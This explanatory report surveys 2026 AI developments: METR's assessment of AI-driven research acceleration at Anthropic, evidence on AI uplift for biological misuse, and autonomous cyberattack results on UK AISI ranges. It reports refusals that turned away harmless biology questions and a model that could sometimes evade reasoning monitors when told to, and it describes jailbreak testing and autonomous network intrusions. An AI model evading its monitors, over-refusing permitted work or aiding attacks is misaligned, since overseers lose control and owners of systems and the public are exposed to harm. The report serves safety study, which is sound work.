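Before METR's assessment, the debate centered on one model, Anthropic's Mythos Preview. Anthropic had fitted a straight line to the index scores of its eight leading models up to Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. The line rose by about 13.6 points a year. Mythos Preview, announced in April, scored about 5.8 points above the line, or roughly five months of progress at the earlier pace (5.8 ÷ 13.6 = 0.43 years).

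A single high point could be the start of a steeper trend or a one-off jump. When Anthropic assumed that a new trend had begun with Claude Opus 4.5, the slope rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, a factor of 1.86. When it moved the start to Opus 4.6, the slope rose from 15.7 to 67.4, a factor of 4.28. The second figure is based on two months of data, so it is weak evidence about the long run. Anthropic attributed the jump to human research and did not share the details.

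The next public model, Claude Opus 4.7, supported the one-off interpretation. It came out nine days after the Mythos announcement and was only one point above the old trend line, within the margin of error. However, Mythos Preview had existed for so short a time that it could have contributed little to Opus 4.7's development.

Mowshowitz accepts that someone who looked only at public models could defend a single jump at Mythos, with the same rate of progress before and after. But the later unreleased models on METR's chart keep rising along the steeper line, which is hard to reconcile with a single jump. Until November, Anthropic had scores directly relevant to this argument that almost everyone else lacked.

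### Has Anthropic crossed its own threshold?

Anthropic's threshold for dramatic acceleration is, in short, a doubling of the rate of progress. The 2026 statements about this threshold all concerned nearly the same number.

Anthropic's public Risk Report in August acknowledged that AI had sped up development considerably, but by less than a factor of two. According to Brinsa, the private version, which METR read, gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". Using figures in the private version, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied an acceleration factor of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

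METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models it had on 15 July was low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold by then. In the same week of November, Anthropic wrote in its IPO filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra concluded that Anthropic had already crossed it. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment and read only the redacted version.

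These statements can all be honest readings of the same data, because the uncertainty is much larger than the distance from the threshold. An estimate of 1.9 is below two, but its interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8. The ratio also depends on the baseline. If progress is now about 29 points a year, it is 2.1 times the 13.6 points in Anthropic's first fit but 1.9 times the 15.5 points in its second. The policy sets the threshold at double the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, so a company that picks a faster period as its baseline makes the threshold harder to reach. A benchmark index also doesn't cover everything that "progress" could mean.

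When a threshold is meant as an early warning, it makes sense to treat a result this close as a crossing, because starting the extra logging and outside review a few months early does far less harm than starting them too late. Anthropic had some reason to round down in August, since it thought its estimate was probably too high, but readers of the public report could not tell how close the result was to the threshold.

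### Cotra's extrapolation

Cotra argues that if AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up researchers by much more than a factor of two. She treats a model's capability as the product of its training compute and "compute multipliers", meaning better algorithms that get more from the same chips. If training compute keeps growing at its old rate, multipliers have to improve perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast for overall progress to double. She uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty about the size and cause of the speed-up.

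Finding multipliers takes both labour and experiments. In Cotra's simple model, the two matter equally:

rate of improvement ∝ √(labour × computing power for experiments)

If only labour increases, it must grow by the square of the desired speed-up, so a two- to threefold speed-up takes 4 to 9 times as much labour. Cotra raises this to about tenfold because some easy ideas have already been used up, as if each researcher had ten days to work in every calendar day. She calls the figure very uncertain but notes that it roughly matches the twelvefold gain that staff report.

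Faster researchers produce a better model sooner, which makes them faster still. Cotra says that if this acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) within a year. The data so far show one doubling of the pace.

Other extrapolations are slower. Mowshowitz quotes Benjamin Todd, who extended Anthropic's internal data on automation and projected that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027, and that nearly full automation was plausible by the end of that year. Davidson takes METR's findings as strong evidence that AI will soon automate AI research, but only moderate evidence that progress will then keep accelerating. He expects full automation to make progress two to three times as fast even if it does not keep accelerating.

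The link between labour and progress is the weakest part of the calculation. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic estimated that researchers would need about a fortyfold gain to double the overall pace, four times Cotra's figure. If Anthropic was right, even a real twelvefold gain could not explain the doubling, and much of it must have come from something besides AI.

### Did extra computing power do part of the work?

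*R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) offers faster growth in the computing power used for experiments as a possible explanation. METR ruled out faster growth in the computing power used to train models, but not in the power used for experiments. If AI lets researchers try three times as many ideas, a sensible company will buy or reassign chips to test them. One of the staff METR interviewed described being able to "spam 10 ideas", and another was "no longer bottlenecked on code", only on ideas and computing power.

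Tadepalli uses a model by Greenblatt in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. If a company increases both inputs by the same factor, labour accounts for 55% of the resulting progress and computing power for 45%. Dividing METR's 80% in this ratio gives 44% for AI and 36% for experimental computing power. The remaining 20% is due to other causes.

The same adjustment would shrink Cotra's estimate. In her model, multipliers improve three times as fast if labour and experimental computing power both triple, so labour need not rise ninefold. Speeding up researchers two or three times is much more consistent with Kwa's calculation and METR's pilot than speeding them up ten times.

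Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of Tadepalli's post, identifies the post's main weakness: the even scaling assumes that each extra chip costs the same as the last, whereas a company short of chips has to take them from training or from paying customers. AI's share would return to 80% if the cost of an additional chip rose about 2.5 times with every doubling. Anthropic also presumably bought the extra computing power because AI had made it worth having, so AI would still be the trigger. But the distinction matters because a speed-up that needs more chips at every turn of the loop can go only as fast as the chip supply allows, and a government could slow it by limiting computing power for research, as Tadepalli suggests.

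### Or is it reinforcement learning, arriving late?

Another objection is that Anthropic has gone through a change that other developers experienced earlier. On Epoch AI's public index, the pace of frontier progress had already risen by 90% in 2024, when reasoning models arrived and AI did far less of the research than it does now. Anthropic's later rise was nearly the same size. The lower estimate of 1.4 for all developers combined also fits this explanation, since some of them had already sped up during METR's baseline period.

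METR's account partly allows for this, since it accepts that other factors helped start the acceleration and credits AI mainly with the pace since then. If reinforcement learning had given Anthropic only a single boost, the later internal models should have fallen back to the old slope, and they haven't. However, Epoch AI found that reasoning models brought both a one-off jump and a trend two to three times as steep. Either explanation would therefore predict a lasting rise, so the index can't distinguish between them.

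Davidson replies that the objection doesn't make the feedback loop harmless. If progress sped up because reinforcement learning made capability easier to gain, the same research effort produces more capability than people had thought. That strengthens the last stage of the loop, though only a little if AI caused most of the acceleration.

METR's pilot is better evidence against the strongest form of the objection, because it measured the work directly rather than relying on a trend line. AI does speed up at least some research tasks substantially. The public evidence can't establish that AI caused 80% of Anthropic's acceleration, and Tadepalli's figure of 44% is about as easy to defend. If the pace rose further, to well beyond double, it would be harder to explain the rise as a delayed effect of reinforcement learning. The rise would probably show up in Anthropic's internal models before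 any of them were released.

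## Does misuse become more severe as models become more capable?

Serious misuse probably becomes easier as models become more capable. It would also become more severe, meaning more deaths per attack, mainly if a model could help someone create a weapon worse than any that exists. In Anthropic's November 2026 tests, expert teams using Claude Mythos 5.2 saved an estimated two to three weeks of work, but graders rated none of their plans above 3 out of 10 for feasibility.

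Biology is the best test case because developers have separate thresholds for known and new biological weapons, and researchers have run a large laboratory trial of whether AI helps beginners.

### The developers' argument

The argument is spread across the companies' thresholds and model reports. Put together, it runs as follows:

1. Few people have the expertise to carry out a serious attack. A more capable model supplies more of that expertise, so more people can attempt one.
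2. The model also fills gaps in an attacker's knowledge and corrects mistakes, so each attempt is more likely to succeed.
3. A model that can stand in for the world's leading specialists lets a team design weapons worse than any now known, so the worst harm from a single attempt increases.
4. Expected harm therefore rises with capability, unless safeguards and defences improve at least as fast.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) covers the first two steps. It places the critical threshold at help that "meaningfully reduces the expertise, resources, or time" an unskilled attacker needs. The claim about worse weapons, which appears in Anthropic's higher biological threshold and OpenAI's Critical level, is the only part of the argument that concerns severity. More attempts and better odds make attacks more frequent, but not necessarily more severe.

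These invented figures show how the parts combine:

| | Attempts a year | Chance of success | Deaths per success | Expected deaths a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 100 | 10 |
| Chance of success rises tenfold | 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 100 | 100 |
| Deaths per success rise a hundredfold | 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| Both rise | 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |

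Initially, an attack succeeds about once every ten years. If only the chance of success rises, an attack succeeds about once a year, and society can learn from each one. If only the deaths per success rise, successful attacks still happen about once every ten years, but each kills 10,000 people. In that case, there would be a 60% chance of five years without a successful attack, so a quiet period would be little evidence of how great the danger is.

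Extra attempts add less harm if the people making them are less able. Suppose 1,000 attempts a year cause 10 expected deaths, and a model draws in 4,000 more attempts, each with a 1 in 100,000 chance of killing 100 people. Attempts would rise fivefold, but expected deaths would rise only from 10 to 14.

### From known weapons to new ones

Anthropic calls its threshold for known chemical and biological weapons CB-1 and its threshold for new ones CB-2. A model at CB-1 mainly increases the number of capable attackers and their chance of success. It can also raise the death toll somewhat, because attackers might use a known agent ineffectively without help. The Frontier Model Forum accordingly recommends that developers also test whether models can help release a weapon. The known agent's properties still limit the harm, and governments have some idea what they would face. A model at CB-2 removes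 that limit because it can help attackers make new weapons.

In May 2025, according to the Frontier Model Forum, the only point of full consensus was the need to measure how much models help low-skilled attackers. Several companies had also set thresholds for help to experts, and Microsoft's were the most finely graded. It rated a model Medium if it gave a PhD-level expert some help with a known threat, and High if it gave an expert meaningful help with a new one. A model was Critical if it either helped an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat or significantly lowered the barriers for a low-skilled person using a known one. Treating these two cases as equally serious makes sense if Microsoft was weighing the number of potential attackers against the damage each could do, since experts are few but could do far more damage.

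### Where Anthropic placed its 2026 models

Anthropic placed Claude Opus 5.5 at CB-1 in the model's September 2026 system card (the report a developer publishes with a new model). It had already given Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5 that rating, and Mythos 5.1 has the same rating in its own card. The rating is partly a precaution, because Anthropic "treats" these models as able to help a beginner make a weapon, and applies the matching protections, without having observed a beginner make one.

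CB-2 has been a closer call. Anthropic wrote that placing Mythos 5 below the threshold was "a much less clear judgment than for previous models", and thought that without safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Anthropic had reworded the threshold shortly before. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* records that the old version covered assisting moderately resourced teams with expert support, whereas the new one requires a model to replace world-leading specialists in developing a new weapon from start to finish. Anthropic called this a clarification, but a model that significantly helps well-resourced attackers fits the old description better than the new one, so the change may have affected the judgment on Mythos 5.

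The evidence on Mythos 5.2 came largely from teams that had up to 16 hours to work on a difficult biological problem with the model. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the results. One scenario concerned bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria), and the other concerned rare earths. Across the two, 27 of 32 participants said they could not have finished in the time allowed without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without it would have taken 15 working days, up from an estimated 8.4 for Opus 5.5.

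Both figures are people's estimates, and neither compares these teams with others working unaided. They also measure labour saved, whereas the CB-2 threshold concerns scarce expert judgement. Anthropic found "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment" in the model, such as citing research that was only superficially relevant and overrating the novelty of small changes to existing work. It concluded that the model was very good at reviewing literature and running computations, but poor at telling which details mattered.

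On this evidence, Anthropic was right to keep Mythos 5.2 below CB-2. Mowshowitz agrees, but complains that the company hasn't explained what result would have changed its mind. He expects someone to find a way around the models' weaknesses eventually, and doubts that tests like these will detect the change in advance. Without a stated cut-off, a series of modest improvements could take a model over the threshold without any single result looking alarming.

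Earlier tests also found that AI improved people's plans without making them fully workable. The system card for Claude Mythos Preview describes trials in which Anthropic had PhD-level biologists plan laboratory procedures. Those with AI scored 0.64 out of 1 and those with only the internet scored 0.37, but even the best plans were not fully viable. The card also lists several automated tests relevant to known weapons but only one relevant to new weapons, so there is less evidence about the new-weapons threshold, which matters more for severity.

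### The trial of 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest test of whether AI makes beginners better at laboratory work, a randomised trial. The trial is relevant to how many capable attackers there are and how likely they are to succeed, but it did not examine how severe their attacks would be.

The researchers recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, none with more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 to use AI models as well as the internet and 76 to use the internet alone. The AI group could choose among the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the filters for dangerous requests switched off. Everyone received four hours of training in using AI before learning which group they were in. They then had 39 four-hour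 sessions in a fully equipped laboratory over eight weeks in the summer of 2025.

The five tasks used harmless materials to represent the main stages of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. Participants had to measure small volumes of liquid, grow cells, assemble DNA, produce a virus and measure genetic material. The researchers gave them goals but no instructions, and had them choose supplies from a list that included irrelevant items. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

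The main measure was how many people completed the three central tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) did so, a difference far too small to be meaningful.

Other results favoured AI slightly. The AI group did better on four of the five tasks. The largest difference was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded, against 55.3% with the internet alone. This difference was just short of statistical significance overall, but was significant among people who attended almost every session. The AI group also succeeded about six days sooner on that task. When the researchers divided the work into 22 smaller steps, the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them.

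Hong and colleagues then combined the tasks in a single statistical model, an analysis they had not planned in advance. They estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 (AI makes success less likely) to 2.62.

So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, by Active Site, the non-profit that ran the trial, points out that one or two lucky participants could have swung the main result. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they saw, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The trial is decent evidence against a huge effect from mid-2025 models, but weak evidence against a moderate one.

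In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 superforecasters (people with a strong record of prediction), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists before the results came out. The respondents forecast completion rates of 12% with the internet and 27% with AI. Both forecasts were too high, and the respondents overestimated the benefit of AI most.

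### Why tests of knowledge overstate the help

By early 2025, OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to an essay for METR (2026) by a co-author of a trial that followed. In that trial, beginners with access to o3 and similar models gained little in the laboratory. A developer that judged its model by exam scores alone would have badly overestimated how much the model could help a novice.

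Part of the loss happens before any lab work begins. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) compared novices with and without AI on biology questions they could answer at a computer. AI made the novices about four times as accurate, and they beat experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores. But they did worse than the models working alone, so they must have asked poor questions, rejected good answers or both. The commentary *Novice Uplift?* reports that accuracy rose from about 5% to 17%, which means the novices with AI were still wrong roughly five times in six.

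Trained people can probably use more of a model's ability because they notice wrong answers and know what to ask next. In a 2024 OpenAI trial, access to GPT-4 raised the accuracy of biologists' plans by 0.88 points out of ten and that of students' plans by 0.25, though neither gain was statistically significant. *Anthropic report* (Gounder, 2026) describes misuse detected by Anthropic that fits this pattern, with five cases in which scientists used Claude for research that could have contributed to biological weapons. Five cases can't establish who the typical misuser is, and scientists may be easier to spot, but the cases are a reason to worry that complete beginners are the wrong group to test. Researchers don't seem to have published a controlled trial of AI's effect on trained biologists in a real laboratory.

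### What a 2025 trial can tell us about later models

Hong and colleagues advise against using their results to estimate the worst case for frontier models. Models have improved since, people have had more practice with them, and the trial included no specialised software that might have made them easier to use. Participants had only 156 hours and could not study between sessions. At the time, Anthropic's threshold for known weapons assumed an attacker with funding and up to a year.

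*Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), a reanalysis of the participants' conversations and notebooks, gives a more direct reason. The paper, written for the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the research institute RAND, examines the DNA assembly task. Before starting lab work on this task, participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA and the right method. They could make both choices at a computer, so AI should have been especially useful.

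The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having requested the correct materials. Only 12 finished the task, which made laboratory skill look like the main obstacle. But many of the 56 had also requested incorrect materials and then used those. Rodriguez and colleagues found that only 29 people had both the right materials and the right method in their last attempt. Twelve of those 29 succeeded, a rate of 41%, compared with 21% under the original count.

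The 41% may be too high an estimate of what everyone could do with good advice, because the people who chose correctly may also have been more careful in the laboratory. But the reanalysis shows that bad advice caused part of the failure. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes and cope better with badly written questions. A similar trial today would therefore probably find more uplift. Nobody can say how much more until someone runs one, and in November 2026 Rodriguez and colleagues still described such trials as future work.

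### Do materials and hands-on skill still stand in the way?

Even if all this is true, the danger may still be small, because an attacker also needs a laboratory, equipment, materials and practical skills. Hong and colleagues supplied the first three and divided the work into separate tasks, but only about 6% of participants completed the central ones. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because video shows technique better than text does. The Frontier Model Forum accepts that information alone may not be enough to create a weapon, and recommends its threshold mainly as a signal for closer assessment or stronger safeguards.

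Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, reply that the simplest route to biological misuse requires only basic laboratory skills. This is an opinion, informed by the roughly 60 years of laboratory experience that they and their co-authors at SecureBio have between them. The trial offers some support. Its designers had expected growing cells to be hard, because people traditionally learn it from a mentor, yet more than half of the internet group taught themselves. The need for hands-on skill is evidently less of a barrier to some tasks than specialists had assumed, but it still stopped nearly everyone at others, including producing the virus.

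The objection is also weaker than it seems. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an attacker has a 10% chance of getting the materials, a 10% chance of working out a sound plan and a 5% chance of carrying it out. If these are independent, the overall chance is 1 in 2,000. A model that raises the chance of a sound plan to 90% raises the overall chance ninefold, to about 1 in 220. The other obstacles keep the risk fairly low, but they would prevent this increase only if one of them were close to impossible to overcome.

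Controls on materials become more valuable as models improve, because they keep working whatever an attacker knows. ScholarPeer's *No Single Safeguard Stops AI-Aided Bioweapons, Analysts Argue* (2026) reports on a policy analysis that proposes nine layers of defence. The analysts think that cutting off information and materials may stop a lone attacker, but that governments mostly can't block a state weapons programme and have to deter it instead.

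The objection that materials and hands-on skill are the bottleneck is also weakest for state programmes. A government, or a well-funded group with trained staff, already has the laboratories and practical skill. It may lack the few hundred specialists who know how to design something new, which is the shortage CB-2 describes. The need for materials and hands-on skill is therefore a stronger barrier to amateurs pursuing known weapons than to the attackers who could do the most harm.

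### Defenders gain too

The same models help people prevent and treat disease. In Portside's *What AI Can and Cannot Do in Biosecurity* (2026), the epidemiologist Katelyn Jetelina describes AI as changing everything from routine public health work to outbreak surveillance. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5, with only high-level human direction, trained a biology model that outperformed a model 100 times its size recently published in *Science*. Misuse becomes less severe if defenders detect outbreaks sooner or produce treatments faster, because fewer people die in each successful attack.

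Defenders also have large advantages, since they far outnumber attackers, can work openly and can buy what they need. But even if a model designs a promising vaccine in a day, people must still test it, manufacture it and distribute it to millions. If slow physical work limits how much AI can help attackers, it also limits how much AI can help defenders. Attackers also choose when to begin, while much of the response to a new disease can start only after someone notices it.

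Whether better models help defenders more than attackers probably depends on preparation. Investing in monitoring and manufacturing before an attack would let defenders use better models. Without that investment, they may have good designs but no way to deliver them. The defenders' gains are a good reason to doubt that more capable AI must make biological attacks deadlier, but they offer little reassurance about a new model released before those investments are made.

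### Can safeguards keep up?

Safeguards could in principle reduce misuse faster than capability increases it. According to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Anthropic sells the same underlying model in two forms. Fable 5.2, which anyone can use, has strong filters for biology and cyberattacks. Mythos 5.2 has looser filters, and organisations doing beneficial work in those fields must apply to use it.

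Using the earlier invented figures, suppose the filters deny help to 99 of every 100 would-be attackers, who are left with their original chance of success. If the model only raises the chance of success tenfold for those it helps, expected deaths rise from 10 to about 11, so the filters prevent nearly all the added deaths. If it also makes each success a hundred times deadlier, expected deaths rise to about 110. Even filters that stop 999 in every 1,000 leave the total at about 20. Filters that are sufficient when a model helps with known weapons can therefore be far too weak when it helps create deadlier new ones.

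The record of misuse so far is mildly encouraging. In its September 2026 threat report, Anthropic (2026) described the most notable misuse it had disrupted since December 2025, including biological cases. Only one case, of illicit distillation, involved Fable or Mythos models. The filters may partly explain this. But Fable had been public for only part of that time, and the company could report only the misuse it had found.

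Filters that work in tests can also fail because they aren't running in practice. Anthropic disclosed in August that its biology filters had not run on traffic from its contractors for eleven months, until April 2026. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* called this the most serious item in the company's Risk Report. The lapse may have done no harm, because contractors are a much smaller group than the public and Anthropic knows more about them.

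Stricter filters also hinder defenders. When Fable 5 came out, its filters sent most biology questions, including many harmless ones, to a weaker model. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced an update that cut these diversions by about 85%. The update helps patients, teachers and doctors. It may also help attackers if the new filters can't distinguish an ordinary question from one step of a dangerous project, since the two can look identical. Any filter also works only until open-weight models match the filtered model's capabilities.

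## What did the models of 2026 show about cyberattacks, and how were they released?

In April 2026, the best AI models sometimes broke into a small, weakly defended test network. By November, the best models were breaking into a hardened one on every completed attempt. Anthropic withheld the first of these models from the public. OpenAI later released models that were probably stronger, with safeguards. Software makers have fixed flaws at record rates since the summer, but British officials have seen more attacks that use AI.

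Much of the evidence comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which builds simulated networks called cyber ranges. AISI gives a model a goal, such as taking control of a particular system, and lets it work without human help. This test is closer to a real attack than separate exercises are, because the model has to complete a long series of steps.

### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

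Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 but did not offer it to the public. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* reports that the company called the model "strikingly capable" of finding and exploiting flaws in existing software. The 244-page system card was Anthropic's first for a model that was not commercially available.

Anthropic's framework has no threshold for cyberattack and did not require the company to restrict Mythos Preview. According to *Overview*, an online summary of the system card, Anthropic restricted the model because of its cyber abilities. Mythos Preview solved every exercise in Cybench, a set of security challenges. In a custom test of exploiting flaws in Firefox, it succeeded 84% of the time, compared with 15.2% for Claude Opus 4.6, which was two months old.

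Anthropic restricted the model to give defenders a head start. It offered access to selected organisations, including Amazon Web Services, through a consortium called Project Glasswing, to help them find and fix flaws. Anthropic committed $100 million in free use and reported that the model had already found thousands of zero-day flaws in critical infrastructure.

AISI tested Mythos Preview on The Last Ones, a 32-step attack on a small company network with weak defences. It was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI concluded that the model could at least attack small, weakly defended systems by itself once someone had gained access to the network. AISI limited each attempt to 100 million tokens, and results were still improving at that limit, so a higher one would probably have raised the success rate.

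A newer version of Mythos Preview finished the same network in 6 of 10 attempts, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. With so few attempts, the improvement could be luck. But the newer version also completed a simulated industrial control system in 3 of 10 attempts, which no model had done before.

### From GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol

Soon after an Anthropic model finished The Last Ones, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 became the second model to do so, also in 3 of 10 attempts. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports AISI's conclusion that the recent gains were not limited to one family of models.

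Weaker models could also catch up with the help of inexpensive scaffolding. In *Booz Allen ranked 18 AI models on hacking*, Constantin (2026) reports that the consultancy Booz Allen tested 18 models on breaking into a live network. Only Claude Mythos finished, but adding scaffolding then closed the gap. Ranking models without scaffolding can therefore exaggerate how much protection comes from withholding the best one.

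At the US government's request, OpenAI first released its next model family, GPT-5.6, as a preview for a small group of trusted partners. A broader release followed. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), published on 9 July, rates all three models in the family High for cyberattack capability, including the strongest, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI first gave a model that rating in February.

In August, OpenAI added GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version for approved security researchers that refuses far fewer of their requests. According to Help Net Security's *GPT-5.6-Cyber refuses security researchers' requests far less often* (2026), OpenAI's researchers used it to find two previously unknown flaws in the Chrome browser, and Google fixed the problem. They also found serious flaws in a popular mobile operating system and a widely used database.

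The Next Web reports that the specialist version did worse than ordinary Sol at discovering flaws and writing reports on them, which OpenAI attributed to its shorter, less detailed write-ups. Ordinary Sol, used through OpenAI's Daybreak programme for approved defenders, performed best on one standard test of exploiting flaws. Much of the value of special access may therefore come from having fewer requests refused.

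### GPT-6 Astra and the Critical rating

On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out a Critical rating for its upcoming model, Astra. It confirmed the rating on 1 September and released GPT-6 Astra to the public two days later, 27 days after the first warning. OpenAI explained that a model with that rating can find new flaws in many well-defended systems and work out how to exploit them without step-by-step human guidance, if it has suitable tools and access.

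Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of developing exploits for known flaws. OpenAI worried that the model had seen some of those flaws in training, so it built a second test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently. On this test, Astra succeeded far more often than GPT-5.6 Sol and generated much less output. It also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In separate expert-led tests, it found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system and developed working exploits for them.

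The evaluation company Irregular also measured an improvement, though a smaller one. In its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the average success rate on individual tasks rose from 94% for Sol to 100% for Astra in simulated network attacks, and from 85% to 100% in finding and exploiting flaws. Success at evading detection hardly changed, going from 51% to 52%. Irregular concluded that Astra could pose a meaningful risk to real systems but had not successfully attacked any fully hardened target.

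That last finding is hard to reconcile with a rating defined by attacks on hardened targets. The two companies may use "hardened" differently, and OpenAI could probably put more effort into bringing out its own model's abilities. OpenAI also had to judge whether success against a browser and an operating system counted as success against "many" critical systems. It was right to choose the higher rating, since unnecessary safeguards do less harm than missing ones.

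### Which safeguards came with Astra?

OpenAI had to guard against people misusing Astra and against Astra taking harmful actions that nobody had authorised. To limit misuse, it trained the model to refuse harmful requests, ran filters on conversations, and set stricter limits for accounts it considered high-risk. It first gave the most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers and planned to extend them to defenders through Daybreak.

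When OpenAI tested attempts to trick the model into helping with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, up from 59% for Sol. But an attacker can try more than once. If ten attempts each had an independent 8.5% chance of success, at least one would work 59% of the time. For Sol, the figure would be over 99%.

Those numbers make the protection look weaker than it is. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) explains that its jailbreak tests leave out the filters, which may catch what the model fails to refuse. Repeated attempts also give OpenAI more chances to notice an attacker. But the test attacks may be less inventive than a skilled criminal's. OpenAI partly addressed this by including attacks from an automated attacker whose prompts it had not used in training.

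OpenAI added monitors to guard against unauthorised actions. They check the model's reasoning and behaviour whenever it uses tools, and can stop a task. OpenAI also encrypted saved versions of Astra and required them to pass alignment tests before staff could use them. But OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra is better than Sol at controlling its written reasoning and could sometimes evade the monitors when testers told it to. The monitors may therefore become less useful as models improve.

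OpenAI warned that the safeguards could also slow or stop legitimate work, including defensive security work and long tasks unrelated to security.

### AISI's hardest network

AISI published its toughest test of these models on 1 December, almost three months after GPT-6 Astra's release. The range, Zero Energy, simulates the network of a fictional company doing sensitive commercial research. AISI spent five months designing, building and securing it with the US firm SpecterOps. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British government's cyber defence agency, reviewed the design. The network had stronger security than The Last Ones and no deliberately planted way in, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026).

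| Model | Successes in completed runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | None | None |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The fastest run, by GPT-6.2 Astra, took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours*). AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, had expected the range to "hold for a lot longer". AISI also saw the models form hypotheses, run experiments to test them, and build or repair their own tools, which it had not seen before in its ranges.

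The results leave little doubt that GPT-6.2 Astra can beat this network. If its true success rate were 75%, it would succeed in all twelve runs only about 3% of the time. But repeated runs on one network are weak evidence about other networks, which may have different defences.

AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the test measured what they can do, not what the public can get them to do. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, lists several other ways in which the test was easier than a real attack:

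- The network had automated protection, but no people or AI systems responding to alarms.
- A setup error let the models reach protected internal systems without first breaking into the outward-facing ones.
- AISI had turned off one Windows security feature that worked badly in the simulation.
- The software lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards.

The lack of active defenders is probably the most important of these. The median run lasted more than 15 hours, which would give an alert security team time to notice and cut off the attacker. Irregular also found that Astra was hardly better than Sol at evading detection, which suggests that active defence would help. The setup error matters too, but it can't explain the whole result, since Sol presumably had the same advantage and still failed.

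Other features of the test may have made the models look weaker than they would be in practice. AISI pointed out that better scaffolding, a larger budget or a human guide could improve their results. The network also had no real users and none of the old, neglected systems that many organisations have. Unlike most real networks, it was small and used no cloud services, which could make an attack either easier or harder.

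AISI judged that the results supported OpenAI's Critical rating for both Astra models. AISI finished testing GPT-6.2 Astra on 13 November, and OpenAI launched it with the Critical rating about a week later. On the day AISI published its results, NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) warned that progress in frontier AI "changes the risk calculus for all organisations".

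### Withholding a model or releasing it with safeguards

The strongest argument for withholding Mythos Preview was that thousands of the software flaws it could find were still unfixed. In *Claude Mythos*, Mowshowitz argued that selling the model to anyone with a credit card would have given attackers exploits for essentially all the world's software. Filters might have stopped most attackers, but a few who got through could still have done serious damage.

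Withholding a model protects against attackers only until they can get a similar one. GPT-5.5 soon matched Mythos Preview's first result on The Last Ones, and Booz Allen's test suggests that scaffolding can make up some of the difference between models. In 2025, open-weight models were 6 to 10 months behind the frontier in AISI's cyber tests, and the gaps were smaller in a later round. With a lag of 6 to 10 months, an open-weight model similar to Mythos Preview would arrive between October 2026 and February 2027, and anyone could run it without filters. AISI cautioned that its findings might not predict how soon open-weight models would catch up after such a large jump.

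Project Glasswing also left out most defenders. A company can invite large cloud providers and security firms, but it can't vet every hospital, small business and volunteer who maintains widely used software. Defenders outside the programme benefit when a member fixes a flaw in software they use, but they can't use the model to check their own systems.

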